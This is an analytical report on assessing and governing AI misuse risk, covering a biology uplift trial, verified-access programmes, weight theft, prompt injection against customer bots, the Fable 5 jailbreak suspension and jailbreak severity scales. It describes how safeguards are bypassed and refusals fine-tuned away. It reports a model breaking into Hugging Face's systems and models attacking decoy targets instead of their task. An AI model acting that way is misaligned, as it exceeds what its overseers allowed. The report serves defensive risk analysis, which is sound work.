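OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and find that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. That last condition requires little if the other developer has almost no safeguards, so the protection comes mostly from the finding about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

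### A capable model and an incapable novice

Marginal risk depends on what people achieve with a model, which the model's score on a biology test doesn't measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is common in gene therapy research.

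The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

The trial ran the models without safety classifiers. This doesn't turn a released model into a helpful-only one, because refusals trained into the weights can remain, so the trial can't replace a test with all safeguards removed. Refusals may not have mattered much, though, since the tasks were harmless.

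The AI group did make somewhat more progress. It was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of its members successfully grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

That is far less than the models' test scores had led people to expect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the other group. The models often got the DNA sequences and materials wrong in the assembly task, and a novice would struggle to notice such mistakes. Some participants also didn't use everything the models offered. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

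An assessor should therefore allow for a loss between what a model knows and what its user can do. How big a loss is hard to tell from this trial. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by *r*, then

**added chance = chance without AI × (r − 1)**

At the central estimate of 1.42, AI adds 42% to the original chance of success. At the top of the range it adds 162%, almost four times as much, and at the bottom it makes success less likely. When the harm is an epidemic, the top of the range deserves a lot of attention, even though the same result would be encouraging, though uncertain, for most products.

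The trial also differed from a real attack. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than starting from nothing. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and get help from other people. The models tested are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

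The trial also shows a gap in the company thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that OpenAI's "High" level for biology doesn't make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a threat or all of them. A developer can't compare the percentage from a laboratory trial with a threshold that doesn't specify one.

### Rare catastrophes and everyday harms

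The rarer a harm is, the less weight observed behaviour deserves. Catastrophic attacks are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If attacks came independently at a constant rate, three years without one would let a provider be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one a year, which no provider would accept for attacks that could kill thousands of people. The attackers who matter are also unusual people who look for the weakest point, so an assessor can learn very little about them from average conversations. For such harms, an assessor has to start with what the model could do without safeguards and give credit only for safeguards that skilled people have tried to break.

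Everyday harms, such as a bad reply to someone who is thinking of suicide or a chatbot encouraging a teenager's eating disorder, happen often enough to measure. If a provider checks a million conversations and finds 100 such replies, the true rate is probably between 80 and 120 per million. Few of these users are trying to get past the safeguards, and safety training is a large part of what protects them. Because two models with the same abilities can treat a distressed teenager very differently, a helpful-only model would be the wrong one to test for these harms.

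OpenAI tests for these harms differently from weapons risks. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main tests keep the safety training but leave out the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. The tests for users under 18 keep the protections for that age group. OpenAI also measures needless refusals, which matter here because a refusal can hurt someone who needs help.

OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use either, because it built the tests from difficult conversations that its earlier models had handled badly. An assessor also needs to know how common such conversations are. If a model fails in 2% of hard cases and one conversation in 1,000 is a hard case (both numbers are invented), it fails in one conversation in 50,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day would then have 2,000 failures a day, a serious problem that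 neither a worst-case test nor a 98% pass rate would reveal.

Fraud and routine hacking fall between the two kinds of harm. Many people attempt them, each success does limited damage, and a provider can learn a good deal from the cases it catches. But some offenders know how to jailbreak a model, and the provider won't catch everyone, so the record probably understates the harm. The estimate without safeguards gives a useful upper limit.

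OpenAI also relies more on observation for influence campaigns. Its governance framework describes monitoring after release as perhaps a better way to deal with manipulation than testing beforehand.

A capable model acting on its own is a harder case, because the danger comes from its behaviour but the damage could be severe and rare. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was running without the new monitoring because, as The Next Web reports, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later based a test on that incident, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Behaviour is the right thing to measure here, and Astra's is a big improvement. But OpenAI cautions that the absence of failures doesn't prove that the model is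 reliable elsewhere, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. A developer shouldn't rely on a clean result here as much as it would for a common harm that it can count in ordinary use.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has a model with dangerous biological abilities and is considering releasing it as open weights, as a hosted service with weak safeguards, or as a hosted service with strong ones.

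For catastrophic misuse, the developer uses the four-factor formula. It estimates that each person who gets the model's full help adds a 1 in 200,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, or five expected deaths per person helped. It also assumes that publishing the weights would attract more attempts.

For everyday harm, it assumes ten million sensitive conversations a year, such as those about suicide or a medical emergency, and one death per 10,000 bad replies.

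| | Open weights | Weakly guarded service | Strongly guarded service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 100% | 80% | 5% |
| Share of ability retained | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Added deaths expected per success | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Expected deaths a year from catastrophic misuse** | **150** | **76** | **4.5** |
| Bad replies in sensitive conversations | 4% | 3% | 1% |
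| **Expected deaths a year from everyday harm** | **40** | **30** | **10** |

An assessor who ignored the safeguards and assumed 20 attempts would get 100 expected deaths from misuse in every column. That is too low for the open weights because it leaves out the extra attempts. It is about a third too high for the weakly guarded service, which is tolerable given how rough the inputs are. For the strongly guarded service it is 22 times too high. That error could lead the developer to spend its next safety budget on misuse, even though everyday replies now cause more than twice as many expected deaths.

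The developer shouldn't add the two totals. The 4.5 deaths are an average based on about a 1 in 220,000 chance each year of losing a million people, and in almost every year the number would be zero. The ten deaths from everyday harm would happen more or less every year. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths will want to see the two figures separately.

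Accounting for marginal risk could change which harm is larger. Suppose a rival has already published an unguarded model that offers 90% of the same help. If attackers can use it just as easily, the added harm per success falls from 5 to 0.5, and expected deaths from misuse fall to 15, 7.6 and 0.45. Everyday harm then exceeds harm from misuse in all three columns.

Without such a rival, the estimate for the strongly guarded service depends mostly on the 5% chance of getting past its safeguards. If someone published a universal jailbreak that worked for one month of the year, the average chance would rise to about 13% and the expected deaths from misuse to 11.6. If the testers had been too optimistic and the true chance was 20% all year, the expected deaths from misuse would be 18, and misuse would again be the bigger danger.

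## Who should have access to which version of a model?

In the worked example, misuse of the same model would cause an expected 150 deaths a year if its weights were open and 4.5 if it were offered as a strongly guarded service. So a developer that can't make a model less capable can still greatly reduce the risk by deciding who gets what kind of access.

### From a chat window to the weights

| Access | Safeguards the user can remove | What the developer should plan for |
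|---|---|---|
| Chat | None, though a jailbreak may get past them | The guarded model, unless testers can jailbreak it quickly |
| Programming interface | The chat product's standing instructions and limits | The same, with many more attempts |
| Fine-tuning service | Refusals trained into the weights | A helpful-only model behind the provider's classifiers |
| Verified access | None, but the provider has already relaxed some | A nearly helpful-only model in one domain, used by people the provider can identify |
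| The weights | All of them | A fully elicited model |

A programming interface lets a customer's software send requests directly to the model. The customer writes the standing instructions, connects their own tools and can automate attempts to break the model's safeguards. A program could make the two dozen or so attempts that might break GPT-6.2 Astra's biology safeguards in minutes. But the provider's classifiers still screen every request, and the provider can easily notice a burst of suspicious requests from a single account. The provider will find it harder to tell who is behind a request when one customer's app serves thousands of people.

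Customers of a fine-tuning service may be able to train the refusals away, as FAR.AI's tests showed, so the provider's safety depends on how good its filters are.

With verified access, the provider switches off some safeguards for people it has checked. They can then get dangerous help without attacking the model, so the provider has to assume that they will get this help, and rely on the checks, monitoring and its ability to withdraw access.

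### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic sells the same model with two sets of safeguards. The current pair came out on 9 November 2026. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards for hacking and biology let it offer Fable to everyone, while organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

R&D World reported that the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had identical weights. In *Same model, different safeguards*, Nachez describes the containment layer on the original pair as a configuration that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separately from the weights. Anthropic can therefore move a customer from one version to the other without retraining the model.

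Fable 5.2 still passes flagged requests to an older model, but API customers have to set this up themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for both versions on only one test, of scientific research tasks. Fable got 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so ordinary users lose almost nothing on that kind of work. The page lists only Mythos's scores for hacking and protein design, so it doesn't show how much Fable's users lose there.

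Anthropic changed its rules for security work on 6 October 2026 by merging two older programmes. Project Glasswing had given Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and the other programme had relaxed the safeguards on weaker models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the generally available models block most security work, so defenders need another way to do it. The new programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2.

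| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

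Each higher tier requires stronger evidence from applicants. Individuals applying for Defense access show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describe their work. A small testing firm with no accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work to get Red Team access. For the top tier, an organisation has to show that it may test such systems and list what it can't do with Red Team access. Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. Joint review makes sense for tools that could shut down a power grid, but it means a European grid operator's access depends partly on the US government.

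Users approved for Mythos don't get a helpful-only model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists activities that stay forbidden in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data. The model may still refuse approved users' requests, and its biology safeguards don't change. Biologists have a separate programme. Anthropic invited only selected US organisations to join it for version 5.1, but now invites organisations to apply for 5.2.

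Access to Mythos has kept widening since version 5.2 came out. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that verified security teams in the US public sector got Mythos 5.2 on 30 November, in an Amazon cloud region built for government work. It is the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on work covered by US arms-export rules.

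### What defenders gain, and what a mistake would cost

The benefits look large. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by October through its own scanning of open-source software. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities have so far been rated critical or high severity. One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used an earlier Mythos model to review eight systems in twelve days, which the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

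We can't tell from these numbers how many of the flaws people would have found with a weaker model, or how many now have a fix. The numbers also come from the most carefully chosen users. Existing Glasswing members are moving into the Specialized tier, while the Defense tier is open to individual researchers with a passport and a paid account. The Glasswing members' record is therefore weak evidence of how Defense users will behave.

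A few bad approvals could greatly increase misuse. Suppose 20 people a year seriously try to misuse a guarded model, and each has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards. On average, one succeeds. If vetting rejects 19 of them but mistakenly approves one, who then gets all the help they want, the expected number of successes nearly doubles, to 1.95.

The real effect is probably smaller, since a verified attacker has given their name, still faces some blocks and usually has to let Anthropic keep their data for monitoring. Many criminals would rather not show a passport. They might steal an approved account instead, which is why the programme has many rules about passwords and keys. Anthropic already makes Defense organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team organisations also have to run background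 checks and control which outside addresses their machines can reach. But applicants attest to these controls themselves, so Anthropic partly relies on their word.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, has two tiers above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development and is open only to approved organisations.

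Anthropic gives even a Defense user its strongest model but restricts the kind of work they can do with it. OpenAI restricts the model as well. According to OpenAI, Blue users get fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. OpenAI also makes specialised hacking models that ordinary customers can't use, and the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs approval beyond Red. OpenAI's approach depends less on software being able to tell defence from attack, but Anthropic's is more useful to an independent researcher with a hard problem.

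The gap between OpenAI's tiers is very wide for offensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access and 1.5% for ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue isn't meant for such work, so a penetration tester who can't get Red approval, for example because they work alone, gains almost nothing from Blue for this part of the job.

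Daybreak is off by default. After approval, an administrator enables it for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app each user then switches it on before making a request. Switching it on takes a few seconds, and having it off by default keeps the relaxed version out of work that doesn't need it.

Neither company lets approved customers pass their access on freely. Anthropic will approve a security firm whose staff use Claude for a client, as long as the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It will also approve some defensive products whose users can't direct the model, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI bars all customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak approval and has a separate scheme for partners such as IBM and Cisco. The companies set these limits because a client who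 could prompt the model directly would be using it without having been vetted.

OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect identity checks to prevent all misuse. It has also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, as *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes. This training should help stop an agent straying from the system it is testing into someone else's, but it does much less against a user who lies about which systems they own.

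Verified access is a sensible way to handle hacking, where the same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who makes it. The case for verified access is weaker for catastrophic biological misuse, because one bad approval could do far more harm and defenders take longer to benefit. Anthropic's decision to start with a few invited organisations in biology therefore seems right, even though it frustrated everyone else.

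### Why a thief gets Mythos

Anyone who stole the weights behind Fable would have Mythos. The thief could run the model without the classifiers, remove any refusals trained into the weights, and train it further on any task.

A developer has to protect a model's weights according to what the model could do without safeguards, even if the developer only ever sells the guarded version. The same applies before release, when the model is stored on a research cluster and may have no classifiers. Serving the model through several cloud companies adds systems and staff that the weights must be protected from.

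The usual reference on protecting model weights from theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting hardware flaws, and defines five levels of security. The first level should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The report gave developers and governments a common scale, but models have become much more useful to steal in the two years since.

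Company policies partly follow the same principle. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for stronger security controls once a model reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI doesn't count refusals when judging whether a model has reached it. Google DeepMind has linked recommended security levels to its capability thresholds. When Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated states. Anthropic has since moved from fixed safety levels towards Risk Reports, so outsiders must rely more on those reports to learn how well it protects a given model.

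That exclusion is a serious gap, because states are also the attackers best able to use what they steal. A model of this size needs a lot of specialised hardware, which rules out most lone criminals. A state would have the hardware, programmers to remove the refusals, and a reason to keep the theft secret. The developer could spend years improving Fable's classifiers while someone else ran the same model without them. But a state that keeps the weights to itself adds only one user, while a criminal group might sell access to thousands.

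### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer that serves its own model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have deleted its own copy and asked websites to do the same, but people who had already downloaded the model would have kept it. Releasing a corrected version doesn't help either, since someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one.

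This makes the timing of a release important. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 90% chance of being safe. A safe model would bring a benefit of 100 a year for three years, while an unsafe one would do net harm of 500 a year. The developer will find out whether the model is safe after the first year.

| Decision | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +300 | −1,500 | +120 |
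| Host the model, and withdraw it after a year if dangerous | +300 | −500 | +220 |
| Wait a year, then publish if safe | +200 | 0 | +180 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Publishing now has a positive expected value but is the worst of the three choices, because the developer can no longer act on what it learns. Open weights have benefits that a hosted service lacks, but in this example publishing now would be the best choice only if those benefits raised the safe model's yearly value by more than two thirds.

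Supporters of open release can object that the developer may never learn what people would do with a model after fine-tuning it, since a hosted trial won't reveal this and downloaded models leave no logs with a provider. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, waiting only delays the benefits. Developers can get some of this information through deliberate testing, as OpenAI did when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous. The objection is stronger for models well behind the frontier, because withholding a model's weights protects hardly anyone if equally capable weights are already public.

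The developer also has to allow for the published model becoming more dangerous in later years as fine-tuning and tools improve. Defences may improve too, which could reduce the added harm. But a developer who is unsure which will improve faster has good reason to start with hosted access, and to publish the weights only if a fully elicited version would be acceptable with some margin.

### Companies that build on a hosted model

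A retailer with a customer-service bot doesn't make these decisions. Most of the danger it adds comes from what it lets the bot read, which tools it gives the bot and what it lets the bot do without human approval.

The typical attack on such a bot is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a product review. The model may treat the hidden text as an order. The person using the bot can be innocent, so checking customers' identities doesn't help.

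Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, because current models don't reliably separate instructions from data. It advised them to concentrate on reducing the damage. In 2023, security agencies from 18 countries endorsed guidelines that likewise called on developers to restrict the actions an AI system can trigger. This kind of worst-case planning takes much less work. The retailer needs to ask what would happen if the bot did exactly what an attacker wanted for an hour, but it doesn't need to know whether the model could help with a weapon.

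| Setting | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show the bot only the current customer's orders | Leaking everyone else's records | Some engineering at the start |
| Cap the size and number of refunds | Giving away large sums | Staff handle a few large refunds |
| Allow connections only to listed addresses | Sending data to an attacker | Someone has to keep the list up to date |
| Replace access keys every week | Long use of a stolen key | Very little once automated |
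| Ask a person before anything irreversible | Deleting records or closing accounts | Short delays |

Ordinary software has to enforce these limits. An instruction telling the bot never to refund more than $50 is just more text, and an attacker's text might override it. If the payment system rejects any refund over $50 and stops after 100 refunds a day, an attacker can take at most $5,000 a day, whatever they persuade the model to do.

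Some restrictions make a model much less useful. A research assistant that can't open web pages is safe from instructions hidden in them, but it also can't do research online. Asking a person to approve every action works badly too, because people who see a hundred harmless requests tend to approve the next one without reading it. OpenAI's coding tool offers a compromise. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI is urging Daybreak users to switch from full access to an automatic review, which checks any action needing elevated permissions and can block one that looks destructive. The reviewer may make mistakes, but it takes users much less time than approving everything by hand.

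Security teams with verified access need these limits even more than the retailer does. To analyse malware, they give the model files written by criminals, and those files can contain instructions too. The provider has relaxed the model's safeguards, so a successful injection could turn a very capable hacking tool against the team's own network. Anthropic's rule on outside connections for its Red Team tier is useful here. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) describes an August version of Mythos access for code scanning that required human review.

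Permissions do little to control what a bot tells people. A chatbot with no tools can still give a sick customer dangerous advice. The company relies on the model's training and any filters it adds to prevent this, so it should test the finished bot with the kinds of conversations its customers have.

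## What should happen when a safeguard fails?

A provider that keeps the weights can always respond to a failure by cutting off access. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, because the US government had learned of a way to bypass its safeguards. The model stayed offline for 19 days.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found that they could prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable.

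On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. No government had applied export controls of this kind to an AI model before. The order took effect immediately and would have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

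The government explained its decision only briefly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration acted on national security grounds because it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the Commerce Department stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The two sides seem to have disagreed about both how serious the problem was and how fast Anthropic should act.

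Anthropic initially described the problem as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by "verbal evidence". It later reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

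On 26 June, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

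The episode also affected later releases. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default".

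### Did one bypass expose the whole model?

The government's order came close to treating the bypass as if it had exposed everything the model could do. It also suspended Mythos, although a way around Fable's safeguards gave little to Mythos users, who were already allowed to look for vulnerabilities. Suspending Mythos makes more sense if officials were worried about the underlying model and who could use it.

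Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little danger, but weaker evidence about the technique that produced them. If the researchers tried the technique only on fairly easy flaws, weaker models would have found those flaws too, even if it could also have led Fable to flaws that no other public model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and unlocked only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. Someone could check this by using the technique on code whose flaws the weaker models miss and seeing whether Fable does as well as Mythos. Anthropic doesn't report such a test in its announcement.

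A provider that assesses only the first version of a jailbreak may underestimate the problem. The UK AI Security Institute developed a different jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours, according to the model card that CNAS cites. At first it worked only in single exchanges, but within days the Institute had extended it to long agentic tasks. That doesn't make it universal, and Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

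Whether to suspend a model while investigating depends on what the suspension costs and how bad the bypass might turn out to be. Let *q* be the chance that the bypass opens up most of the model's dangerous abilities, *H* the expected harm per day if it does, and *C* the daily cost of a precaution that would stop that harm. The precaution is worth taking if

**q × H > C**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *H* is $200 million and a full suspension costs $10 million a day. The provider should suspend the model if *q* is above 5%. Sending every security question to a weaker model instead, at $1 million a day, would be worth doing if *q* is above 0.5%.

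The less drastic precaution, however, depends on a classifier to recognise the security questions, and a jailbreak that disguises a request from one classifier may disguise it from another. If the provider can't rule that out, it may have to suspend the model after all.

The provider should also repeat the calculation as it learns more. On the first day, it may know only that a credible group got past the safeguards, and *q* could easily be 20%. If two days of testing on harder tasks turn up nothing that weaker models can't do, *q* might fall below 1%, and the case for a full suspension disappears. One bypass therefore justifies assuming that the dangerous abilities in that domain are exposed while testers find out how far it goes, but not for weeks. If Anthropic was right about Amazon's technique, it could have restored Fable well before the end of June.

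### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how bad the bypass was. Soon after Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

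An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools already do the same | Expert-level output, or a big saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many different attacks or targets it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of task |
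| Ease of weaponization | The work needed to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted researcher | Already public |

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill with language models. A jailbreak could save an expert hacker weeks of work and still be so awkward that few people could use it. Capability gain is also lower if only some of the model's exploits work and it takes an expert to tell which, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

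The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher but never lower. An assessor might raise it because one output is extremely dangerous, no fix will be ready soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another open flaw. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other three axes.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass provided no capability gain, so it would have scored CJS-0 even if anyone could have found and used it. Someone who thought the technique could find flaws that other models couldn't would score it much higher. Using the scale wouldn't settle that disagreement, but it would have narrowed the argument to capability gain, which both sides could test.

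Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used tool for recording what a program does. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

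A severity score therefore needs a date, and someone has to revise it as tools change. The score could also rise if the same technique works on a stronger model. Struppek and colleagues took a jailbreak written for an earlier model and used it unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If V4-Pro can do more than the earlier model could with the same prompt, the jailbreak has become more serious even though nobody has improved it.

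Like any measure of marginal risk, the score also falls if a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though the public is then in more danger. A company can reasonably use the score to decide which of its own problems to fix first, but a government that used it to judge public safety could be badly misled.

Adding the axes together can also produce odd rankings. Suppose all four run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public jailbreak that gives slight help with many tasks might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret technique that gives experts a severe new ability against a few targets might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Adding makes some sense if each point multiplies the risk by about the same amount, because it is then equivalent to multiplying the risks, as the four-factor formula does. But publishing a technique can then add as many points as going from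 trivial help to expert help. Assessors can raise the second score at their discretion but cannot lower the first, so the scale will probably overrate some minor jailbreaks that are widely available.

### Rival scales

CNAS proposed its own four axes in June. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long task. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth and should probably add one. A jailbreak that works only in single exchanges may be far less useful for a real attack, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that jailbreaks reduce performance more on long tasks.

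CNAS also wants someone other than the developer to do the scoring. CAISI and the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity for the US government, would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. Depending on the result, they might ask for a simple patch, require users to verify their identity or, at the extreme, cut off public access. Testing several companies' models would show directly how much one jailbreak adds. But the process would have to be very fast, because a public jailbreak can spread in an afternoon.

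In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a version for the industry. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. Agreement among those six companies would help, but SpaceXAI and DeepSeek aren't members, and FAR.AI found their models very cheap or quick to jailbreak.

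Ferreira compares the Forum's proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of CVSS and in two related systems, EPSS and SSVC, which exist because teams can't decide which flaws to fix first from a severity score alone. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. SSVC takes a team through a series of questions to decide what to do about a flaw.

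Anthropic's draft partly addresses this, since a public jailbreak that is easy to use is more likely to cause harm. But none of its axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak, which a hosted provider can often learn from its logs. Active use does affect the response. Anthropic says it would immediately start work on temporary protections if, for example, someone were using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

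### Narrow bypasses, universal jailbreaks and stolen weights

| | Narrow bypass | Universal jailbreak | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | One behaviour or a few | Most of the dangerous help in a domain | The whole model |
| Can the attacker add skills by fine-tuning? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the provider see it in use? | Partly, from its logs | Partly, from its logs | No |
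| Can the provider fix it? | Usually | Usually, though variants may survive | No |
| What to plan for | The reported behaviour and close variants | A helpful-only model in that domain until the fix holds | A fully elicited model, permanently |

A provider can usually patch a narrow bypass by training a classifier on examples of it. Anthropic's new classifier has a success rate of over 99%, but that figure applies to the technique as Amazon reported it. An attacker would change the wording, so the provider has to test variants before it considers the problem fixed. It also has to weigh the extra false alarms. If a bypass gives an attacker no added capability, leaving it alone may be better.

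Anthropic calls a jailbreak prompt "universal" if it unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour, while CNAS uses the word for jailbreaks that work on many different requests, even in unrelated domains. A company could call a jailbreak "non-universal" because it doesn't work for biology, even if it works for every kind of hacking. Anyone planning a response should find out which requests the jailbreak was tried on.

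After a universal jailbreak is found, it makes sense to plan for the model's full underlying ability in the domain the jailbreak covers, because strong models lose so little on short questions when jailbroken. The provider can usually patch the jailbreak, but people who have already used it keep the answers they got. The provider should therefore also search its stored conversations for earlier use, and the need for that search is one of the better arguments for keeping customers' data for 30 days.

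Providers should have this plan ready because a good defence can become outdated quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for one of its defensive methods in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack the next month.

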